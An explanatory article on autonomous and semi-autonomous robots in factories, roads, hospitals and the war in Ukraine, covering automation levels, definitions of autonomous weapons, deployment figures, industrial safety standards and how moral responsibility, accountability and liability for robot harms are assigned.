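# Autonomous and semi-autonomous robots in industry, war and civilian life, and why people still answer for what they do

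## What autonomous robots are and what responsibility means

An autonomous robot is a physical machine that, once started, senses its surroundings and chooses its actions for a task without further human input. An example is a robotaxi crossing a city with nobody at the wheel. A semi-autonomous robot performs some functions itself while a person performs or approves others, or stands ready to take over, as when a car holds its lane while the driver watches the road. Both kinds are also used in factories, operating theatres and war. When one of these machines hurts somebody, people look for a person who should have prevented it. Finding the right person depends a good deal on which decisions the machine was making at the time and which ones people were making.

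### From sensing to acting

Most such robots run a loop. Software turns measurements from sensors (cameras, laser rangefinders, force gauges in the joints) into a model of the scene, which might include a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, walking left at about one metre per second. A planner compares possible actions against that model and picks one, motors and brakes carry it out, and the sensors measure the changed scene. In a car this happens many times a second. An error in one step can affect the steps after it. If the software mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow, the planner may pick an action that would be sensible if no pedestrian were there.

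Robots differ a lot in what determines their actions. An old-fashioned factory arm repeats a programmed sequence, such as moving to point A, closing the gripper, and moving to point B. If the part it is meant to pick up is missing, the gripper closes anyway. If somebody's hand is in the way, the arm keeps moving unless a separate safety device stops it.

A rule-based controller reads its sensors and applies conditions that an engineer wrote. One braking rule is to brake whenever the gap to an obstacle falls below *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the threshold is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. Anyone who has the formula can predict that at this speed the robot will brake if the gap is 14 metres but not if it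 is 16.

Nobody writes the rules that a learned controller follows. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the outputs match a set of examples, or until the robot scores well through trial and error. Engineers choose the examples, the scoring and the tests, but they can't tell from the parameters what the robot will do in a scene unlike any it trained on. Much of the philosophical argument about responsibility for robots starts from this limit on what engineers can foresee.

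Robots usually combine learned behaviour with written rules. For example, a learned network detects a pedestrian and a written rule applies the brakes. A robot can also be autonomous without learning. The Turkish outlet Anews notes that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. They need only a sensor and a fixed description of the target.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. It is also more useful to judge autonomy by function than by whole machine, because most machines do some things alone and others only on command.

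Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work of an automated system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A cockpit collision warning automates the first two almost completely and leaves the pilot to choose a response and carry it out.

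Parasuraman and colleagues described degrees of automation with a ten-point scale that Sheridan had earlier developed with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

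The four stages can affect one another. Suppose software scans a thousand images and shows an operator only one, with a red box around a truck. Formally, the machine analyses and the person selects, but the person has only one option, so the analysis has largely determined the selection. The three researchers recognised something close to this when they warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The stages are therefore best read as a record of who has the job at each step, and separate evidence is needed to show how much influence each had over the outcome.

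### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about robots, especially weapons, often reduce the middle of that scale to three phrases. A person is "in the loop" if the robot needs approval for each action, "on the loop" if the person can watch the robot and stop it, and "out of the loop" if the person can do neither while the robot acts. These match levels 5, 6 and 7 fairly well.

The phrases are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out. A person's actual control depends on how the system works, how its users deploy it and whether the operator can step in before it acts. An operator is "on the loop" whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to veto an action.

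Two more terms describe the limits of a robot's independence. Its operating domain is the places, conditions and tasks for which it is designed and permitted to act by itself, such as mapped streets in one city, in daylight, without snow. Its fallback is what happens when it cannot continue, which is either that a person takes over or that the robot brings itself to a safe state. A car might stop at the kerb. A safe state is harder to find for an attack drone in its final dive, because it may explode wherever it comes down.

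### The driving levels

The best-known attempt to put all this into a standard comes from SAE International, an engineers' professional body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels:

- **Level 0, no driving automation.** The driver does all the sustained driving.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The car steers or controls its speed, but not both at once.
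- **Level 2, partial driving automation.** The car does both, and the driver supervises.
- **Level 3, conditional driving automation.** The system does the whole driving task within its domain. The person in the seat may stop watching but must take over on request.
- **Level 4, high driving automation.** The system does the whole task and its own fallback, within its domain.
- **Level 5, full driving automation.** The system does the same wherever a human driver could manage.

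The levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in the next street. They are also a poor guide to technical difficulty, since a level 4 shuttle may only circle a campus at walking pace, while a level 2 system may steer across a continent. Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's level, even though it works without human input and lives may depend on it, because SAE International grades only sustained driving by the system.

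The person's job changes from level to level. At level 2 the car controls steering and speed, but the driver must still do the first three of the four stages in parallel with it, by watching the road, understanding it and deciding whether the car is about to make a mistake. In traffic-jam assist, an example in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the car follows the queue and keeps to its lane while the driver monitors the surroundings, ready to take control at any time. There may be no warning, so noticing the problem is part of the driver's job. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must take over the entire task immediately whenever that becomes necessary.

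At level 4, the feature handles its own failures and its own exit from the operating domain, so nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips where a person must drive the whole way, trips where safety requires a person to drive when prompted, and trips where the prompt matters only for reaching the destination. On the last kind, a passenger who sleeps through the prompt is delayed in a parked car. The duties of a level 2 driver pass at level 4 to whoever set the limits of the domain, tested the car and sent it out.

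Level 3 falls between these. An older edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), explains that the level exists because driving and fallback are separate abilities. A system may drive well inside its domain but be unable to get itself to safety after some failures, so it needs a person who will respond when prompted.

SAE International defines these roles by how the system is designed, not by what people actually do. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* likewise says that a level 2 system does not become level 3 when the driver looks away. The definitions assign the driver a job, but they don't establish that a person can do it for hours on end. A critic of level 2 can accept every definition in the standard and still think the driver's role is unreasonable. The standard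 is also a recommended practice with no legal force of its own, so legislatures and courts may divide the duties differently.

### Four machines compared

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarised, operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence includes a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage and software that appeared to use visual recognition. This account is a reconstruction and could be wrong.

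| Robot | Acquires information | Analyses it | Selects the decision | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated surgical robot | Robot's camera, which the surgeon aims | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot's instruments, following the surgeon's hands |
| Factory arm with a fixed program | Arm's joint sensors, which register only its own position | Engineer, beforehand | Engineer, beforehand | Arm |
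| Robotaxi at level 4 | Car's sensors | Car's software | Car's software; the passenger picks the destination | Car |
| Homing drone, as reported at Zaporizhzhia | Drone's camera, once operators have sent it to the place | Drone's software | Operators pick the place, software picks the object | Drone |

The surgical robot may be the most intricate machine in the table, but it makes no decisions. Some other surgical robots do more by themselves, and surgeons have a separate set of levels for them. The factory arm makes no decisions either, though it works without anyone taking part. An engineer who may have left the company years ago made the decisions for it. The arm neither senses its surroundings nor chooses what to do, so it isn't an autonomous robot by the definition at the start.

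The robotaxi makes the choices at every stage of driving. Its passenger chooses the destination, but that doesn't make the passenger a driver, because SAE International excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task. The drone's row has two entries under the third stage, and much of the diplomatic argument about autonomous weapons concerns cells like that one.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

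An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it in nearly the same words. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect (heat, shape, movement, speed) with a stored target profile and attacks when they match. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control, choosing each target, is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its navigation. A weapon that fires unless a supervisor stops it seems to meet the definition, because it selects and attacks targets by itself when the supervisor does nothing. "Autonomous" therefore seems to include some weapons that are not "out of the loop".

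Governments took more than a decade to agree on anything similar. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a description by consensus. The wording, which Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination and stated that a system stays within the description even if an operator sets the parameters of the target.

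Sari thinks that dropping "functionally integrated" matters. The old wording excluded, for example, a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, because the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, he argues, any sensor or computer in a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. The group's chair held that the two phrases mean the same thing.

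The chair gave two further readings in the closing session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. The first was that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as one military formation, and a class of targets from which the system picks. Under this reading, a system that picks from a class counts as autonomous.

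On that reading, the Zaporizhzhia drone looks like an autonomous weapon, if the reports are right. The operators chose a petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. If a pilot had marked one tank on a screen and left the drone to steer itself in, a person would have selected the target, possibly using the same aircraft. The chair's two readings are hard to reconcile here, because the capability test depends on what the machine can do, while the rule about target groups depends on how people used it on the day.

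Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the September text as non-binding. Anews reports that in November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years and left open the legal form of any eventual instrument.

### Three senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers at least three relations between a person and a harm. Moral responsibility means that it is fitting to praise or blame someone for an act or outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The same person often has all three, which is why people use one word for them in everyday speech.

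They can also occur separately. Suppose a factory arm in a bottling plant sits behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when anyone interrupts them. One night a technician, fed up with false stops, bridges the sensor with a piece of wire and tells nobody. The next morning the arm breaks a cleaner's wrist.

The technician deserves the blame. He knew what the curtain was for, he knew that people walked through there, and he could have reported the fault. The safety manager knew nothing about the wire, and suppose her monthly checks were as thorough as anyone could ask. She still has to sit down with the inspector and explain why the checks missed it, and the inspector can close the line if the answer is poor. The owner was abroad and did nothing wrong. He pays the cleaner's compensation anyway, because in this plant's country, as in many others, employers owe it for injuries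 at work whoever was at fault. (If a court also fined the technician, that would be liability too, of the penal kind.)

The arm hardly matters in this example, because it only replayed a sequence. A different arm might have a learned controller and no light curtain, and might pass every test but then misread the cleaner's sleeve as packaging. The manager would still have to explain and the owner would still have to pay, but it would no longer be obvious that anybody was to blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case where no person can fairly answer for the harm.

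## Where autonomous and semi-autonomous robots are in use

How often such a case could arise depends partly on how many robots choose their own actions, and that number is hard to find. Trade bodies count machines, transport regulators count journeys, and armies count missions or strikes. Few of them record how much each machine decides for itself, so this has to be inferred from the robot's job and how people control it.

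### Factories

About 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. That is 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots during the year. Chinese factories installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, and bought more than half of those from Chinese manufacturers. The United States came second with almost 38,500, and Japan third with about 36,000. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

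The federation's total of 5 million covers both arms that repeat a fixed sequence, like the one in the bottling plant, and arms that use cameras to work out how to pick parts from a jumbled bin. Only the second kind is autonomous. The total doesn't separate the two, but fixed sequences are the traditional use, so most of the 5 million probably have little autonomy.

Factories can do without autonomy because engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot. If every car door arrives in the same place and at the same angle, an arm with a fixed program can weld it, and the arm's predictability is an advantage. Cameras and learned software become worth their cost when the parts vary. The International Federation of Robotics thinks that progress in artificial intelligence, machine vision and sensing is widening the range of jobs robots can do, which suggests that a growing share of arms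 make some choices.

The federation attributes the demand to ageing populations and to some companies moving production to countries with high wages or too few workers. It also says robots have become easier to program and to fit into a production line, which makes them affordable for new kinds of customer.

### Warehouses, hospitals and homes

Service robots do jobs outside industrial production, such as carrying goods or cleaning floors. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them. Hospitality robots, which are mostly mobile guides, information points and telepresence machines, came second, and professional cleaning robots came third.

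These figures are weaker than the factory ones. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so true sales are presumably higher by an unknown amount. The sample also changes from year to year, so the federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The figures cover a single year's sales, whereas the 5 million factory robots are all those in operation.

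Robots sold in the same category can differ a lot in what they decide. One warehouse cart follows a line on the floor and stops if something blocks it, while another plans its own way round a dropped pallet. In both cases, people or scheduling software decide what to move and where. A telepresence robot, essentially a video screen on wheels, may decide nothing because the person on the screen steers it.

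Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots, an increase of 57%. The federation attributes the increase to better clinical results and growing acceptance among health professionals. Surgeons still make the decisions when they operate a robot remotely, so the rise in sales does not mean that surgery by autonomous machines grew by 57%.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (idw, 2026), an announcement on a German science news service, reports that the International Federation of Robotics included humanoid sales in its yearbook for the first time in 2026. About 7,000 full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres, were sold to commercial and professional users in 2025. The federation says that most current applications are specialised and often require a person to operate the robot remotely. A humanoid can therefore look far more independent than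 a fixed robot arm even while a person controls it from another room. The federation adds that safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case are holding back wider use.

Consumer robots outnumber all of these. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million in 2025, mainly household machines for the mass market. A robot vacuum cleaner fits the definition of an autonomous robot quite well, because once somebody starts it, it senses the furniture and picks its own path. Its worst likely mistake, though, is to miss a patch of carpet or damage a cable. Few of its many choices matter, so a count of autonomous robots is a poor measure of risk unless it also takes account of the harm the robots can do.

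Labour shortages are the main reason for adopting professional service robots. The idw announcement, from the Fraunhofer IPA research institute, mentions a shortage of skilled workers, ageing populations and pressure for productivity and flexibility. Renting also encourages adoption, because a warehouse that rents robots avoids a large upfront purchase. Renting is already the dominant business model in the United States, according to the federation.

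### Roads

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By 2026 it was reporting more than 500,000 a week and had expanded to 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

The best detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used these filings to put Waymo's September total at 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from September 2025. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. Ride counts therefore miss nearly half of the driving that a cyclist might encounter.

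Waymo does not publish the exact size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown by city, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and smaller numbers elsewhere. The minimum figures add up to 3,600, plus "dozens" in each of four more cities. This is consistent with the nearly 3,900 robotaxis that Waymo recalled in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is harder to accept. That is more than 900,000 a week, far above the company's own figure, and it assumes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, nearly as many as Hubbard found in all of California in September.

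Within their operating domain, the cars make all the driving decisions, though remote staff help when one gets stuck (about 4 such stops per 100 rides in California). People still decide how large the domain is. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active closure on US Route 101. The company then paused freeway rides in all five markets where it had offered them, including those outside California (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

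The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reports that the service had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo's cars covered about 54 million kilometres in California alone in the same quarter. The comparison is rough because Baidu's figure is unaudited and may include test drives with a safety driver. Apollo Go is still only testing in some places, such as London and Hong Kong.

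*China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, names WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta as Apollo Go's rivals. According to the story, Tesla is seeking to expand its fleet of Cybercab robotaxis, which drive with a neural network trained on video of human driving. The story also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035. The leading American robotaxi company has around 4,000 cars.

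Robotaxis are commercially attractive because companies don't have to pay drivers, though they still have to pay for vehicles and for training their models. Waymo also argues that its robotaxis are safer, and Potter cites its claim that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over their rider-only miles than human-driven vehicles, but this is the company's own comparison.

Robotaxis are also rare compared with ordinary cars that have driver assistance. Autonomy is often easier off public roads. A mining company can close a haul road to everyone else and run driverless trucks along a few fixed routes, which also keeps drivers away from a dangerous site. A farmer may let a tractor steer itself along a satellite-guided line while he watches the sprayer. Delivery drones typically fly a planned route while someone monitors them from the ground.

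### Drones in Ukraine

The largest numbers of military robots on public record come from the war in Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year, and he wants to double that with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

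Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), the serviceman and former member of parliament Yegor Firsov puts planned output at 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching the picture from an onboard camera. Firsov says that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones, which would bring the total to at least 16 million. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) misstates the increase in its title. The ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, so deliveries, not production, had risen by about 270%. A government at war also has reasons to impress both its allies and its enemy. These claims can support a figure about as precise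 as "roughly ten million a year".

A pilot can steer an FPV drone to impact as long as the radio link holds, but jamming can cut that link. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes such electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy in drones.

There are two ways around jamming. One is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and gives the enemy no signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its choice suggests that jamming doesn't have to end human control, because a cable lets the pilot keep steering until the drone hits.

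The other way is to let software finish the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, or 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. Its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that such software can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. The name "AI drone" makes it easy to confuse the last two, but only a drone that chooses its own target counts as an autonomous weapon.

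Long-range drones can fly alone without choosing what to attack. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts Ukraine's production at about 300 a day, with a plan to reach 1,000. Such a drone may spend hours in the air without a pilot, but if it flies to coordinates its crew loaded before launch, people chose the target.

Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* gives the closest available figure for how many strikes involve software that selects the target. A tenfold rise doesn't show what share of strikes are AI-guided, which could have gone from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to half. "AI-guided" also doesn't distinguish homing on a marked target from choosing one. Ukraine's defence ministry has run trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, then detect and acquire a moving armoured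 vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The software seems to find the target in these trials, but it is unclear whether a pilot approves the attack.

Outside observers have little evidence to show whether a drone was piloted or homing. Both may be the same model, and a unit can fit a guidance computer and then leave it switched off. The account of the Zaporizhzhia strike depends on evidence from the wreckage, and most strikes get no such investigation.

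An expert who spoke to UNN expects drones to need operators for years. He fears that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and threaten friendly forces or civilians. But he also describes a drone that searches for and identifies its target by itself once an operator has guided it to the area, much as the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly did.

### Ground robots and foreign programmes

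Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were supply runs. FPV drones have made the area near the front so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can no longer deliver supplies or collect the wounded there, and the defence ministry presents the robots as a way to reduce the risk to soldiers. One robot may account for many of the missions counted. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have good reason to log every one.

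Some ground robots carry weapons. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault that Russian drones defeated, and expects more such assaults because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. An assault without soldiers isn't necessarily autonomous, since operators can steer the robots and fire their weapons from a distance.

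Counts of Russian ground robots are less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally of 3,213 since 2022. The figure for 2026 alone can't exceed the five-year total if both count the same thing. Neither is a safe basis for estimating how many robots Russia has.

The US military is buying some of Ukraine's wartime drones. Under its Drone Dominance programme, which aims to supply modern, affordable drones, the Pentagon placed an additional order for 1,320 F10 strike drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, according to UA.News. These are FPV drones, so the order is poor evidence of a move towards autonomous attack. Ukraine's factories would make that many drones in about 70 minutes at a rate of 10 million a year, though this order is only one part of the American programme. The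 Chinese military's robots are even harder to count because it does not publish tallies like Ukraine's.

### Numbers compared with autonomy

| Robots | Number | What the number measures | What the machine typically decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | Sales in 2025, from a sample of suppliers | Where to clean next, for a robot vacuum cleaner |
| Ukrainian drones | About 10 million | Claimed yearly production | Little or nothing under a pilot's control; some home on or choose a target |
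| Factory robots | 5 million | Robots in operation in 2025 | Little or nothing with a fixed program; some choose how to grip a part |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 | Sales in 2025, from a sample of suppliers | At most, a route |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | Sales in 2025, from a sample of suppliers | Nothing, if the surgeon operates it remotely |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 | Sales in 2025, from a sample of suppliers | Depends on how much a remote operator does |
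| Waymo robotaxis | About 4,000 | Estimated fleet in 2026 | All the driving within the operating domain |

Robotaxis are the least numerous robots in the table and make the most demanding decisions. Consumer robots are the main exception to the pattern because they are numerous and fairly autonomous, but they are slow, light and confined to the home.

Cost probably explains much of this. A fixed program is cheaper and easier to test than a learned controller, so a factory that can control the position of every part has little reason to buy anything more advanced. A remote pilot with a working link can handle situations that a homing computer can't. Autonomy becomes attractive when fixed programs and remote pilots both fail or cost too much, as on a public street that no engineer can rearrange, or in the last few hundred metres before a target when jamming has cut the link.

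## How limits are set in advance for factory and surgical robots

Engineers can settle most of what a factory robot may do before anyone works beside it. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels about 25 centimetres in the time a person takes to react to something they see, so a supervisor with a stop button is a poor last defence. It is safer to decide beforehand how fast the arm may move near people and what will make it stop.

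The main rules for factory robots are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since a bare arm has no tool or job yet (ISO, 2025). Part 2 is for the people who build the arm into a production line, and it covers the stages from installation through maintenance to dismantling (ISO, 2025). The standard doesn't cover military, medical or consumer robots.

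### Hazard assessment and fences

Setting limits starts with a hazard assessment. An engineer lists the ways a robot arm could hurt someone, such as crushing a hand against a table or throwing a part it failed to grip, and judges how likely and how severe each injury would be. The severity scale in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* starts at 1 for startling the operator, rises to 5 to 6 for deep cuts and crushing that needs treatment, and goes higher for fractures. Some risk always remains, and the assessment records who judged it acceptable.

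Engineers remove what hazards they can by design, guard against others and warn people about the rest. They also have to assume that parts will fail. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains that a robot arm must not endanger its surroundings when its electrical, hydraulic or vacuum supply fails. One precaution is a mechanical stop, which keeps a joint from turning too far even if the software is wrong.

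A fence is a simple safeguard. Opening its gate trips a switch that stops the arm, so the system doesn't need to detect where people are. But a fence also prevents people and robots from sharing a job. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three setups for fastening collars to an aircraft fuselage: a fence, fixed sensors around the work area, and a safety zone that moves with the robot. Some of the collars are hard to reach, so it makes sense for a person to fasten those while the robot fastens the others, which a fence would prevent.

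*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four ways to work without one:

- **Safety-rated monitored stop.** The arm stands still while a person is in the shared area, and a safety circuit cuts its power if it moves.
- **Hand guiding.** A person leads the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** The arm slows or stops as people approach, so that it never touches them while moving.
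- **Power and force limiting.** The arm may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one number, the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines it as the minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before it hits the person. Sensors around the work area track both of them, and a computer updates the distance as they move. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that work near people, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives it as:

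*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

*S*h is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops. *S*r is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, and *S*s is its stopping distance. *C* allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensor registers it. *Z*d and *Z*r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.4 seconds.

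- *S*h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 metres
- *S*r = 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres
- *S*s = ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.20 metres

These add up to 1.10 metres. If the margins are 0.2 metres for reaching in and 0.1 metres for sensor error, the robot must begin stopping when the person is 1.4 metres away.

Most of that distance comes from the person's walking, which the engineer can't control, but slowing the robot gives the person less time to walk before it stops. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking, the robot stops in 0.1 seconds and the first three terms shrink to about 0.36 metres. This is why such robots slow down when somebody is close and speed up when the person leaves. Each tenth of a second that a slow sensor adds to the reaction time increases the distance by 26 centimetres.

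The result depends on the assumed walking speed. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* describes a related standard that uses 2 metres per second in some cases, which would raise the distance from 1.10 metres to 1.30. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would need 1.80 metres. The engineer has to decide beforehand whether people run in that part of the factory.

### Force limits

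If people must handle the same part as the robot, the engineer can't keep them apart, so he or she limits the force of contact instead. Slowing the arm helps, because halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. The surroundings also matter, because a hand against a steel table can't give way as a free hand can when the arm bumps it, and the arm may go on pressing.

According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition of the standard divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. Even a low-force arm becomes dangerous if someone fits it with a blade. IDEC, which sells automation equipment, says the standard has replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change makes sense because the arm needs to be assessed together with its tool, its task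 and the place where it works.

### Injuries and deaths

South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, or about 34 a year, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Of these accidents, 355 happened in manufacturing. The figures aren't adjusted for the growing number of robots, so they can't show whether robots became safer. The risk-assessment paper with the severity scale cites an analysis of injury data from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. In that analysis, severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common in accidents with stationary robots, often because the robot had pinched or pinned the worker.

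*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the 1984 death of an operator with 15 years of experience in die-casting, who had apparently finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He was working with a robot that moved cast parts from one machine to another when the back of the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar and killed him. He must have been on the robot's side of the bar, where it could not protect him and was itself a hazard.

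People sometimes have to go past the guards to clear a jam, replace a cable or teach the arm a new position, and they may need the arm powered to find a fault. They usually switch off the power and padlock the switch so that nobody can restart the arm from outside. If the arm has to move, the technician runs it slowly with a hand-held switch that stops it when released. In both cases, safety depends on a person following a procedure.

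A bypassed guard is worse, because other people still rely on it. The cleaner in the bottling plant could not have known that somebody had wired around the light curtain. The hazard assessment should have covered how often the curtain stopped the line for no reason, because a guard that keeps interrupting work gives people a motive to bypass it.

### Learned behaviour

A hazard assessment is easiest when the assessor knows every movement the arm can make, but nobody knows this when the controller is learned. The usual solution is to impose a limit that the learned software can't change. For example, a network may choose any path to a part in a bin, while a separate speed limiter, written and tested in the ordinary way, stops the arm whenever someone comes within 1.4 metres. The assessor can then assume the worst path and check only the limiter.

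Limits set in advance work well against collisions, but less well when the danger comes from what the robot chooses to do, such as when it stays within its speed limit but leaves a heavy part on the edge of a shelf.

The limiter may also depend on machine learning. The framework in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* uses neural networks to locate people and raises the arm's speed when they are far enough away. If the network misses someone crouching behind a pallet, the formula uses the wrong distance and the robot moves too fast.

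Testing can't fully make up for this. To be 95% confident that a system has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours of testing without such a failure, which would take one robot roughly 340 years. A hundred robots could do it in three and a half years, but only if the tests resemble real use. Retraining the network would put the result in doubt.

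### Robots that fall over

All the methods described so far rely on a robot being safe once it stops. An arm bolted to the floor usually is, because its brakes can hold it when the power goes off. A walking humanoid relies on continuous active control for balance, as Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* explains. An emergency stop that cuts power to its motors therefore makes it fall.

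A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone almost 1.7 metres away if it falls, which is further than the 1.4 metres in the worked example. It could kneel before switching off, but kneeling requires working motors and software, and a fault in either may be the reason for the stop.

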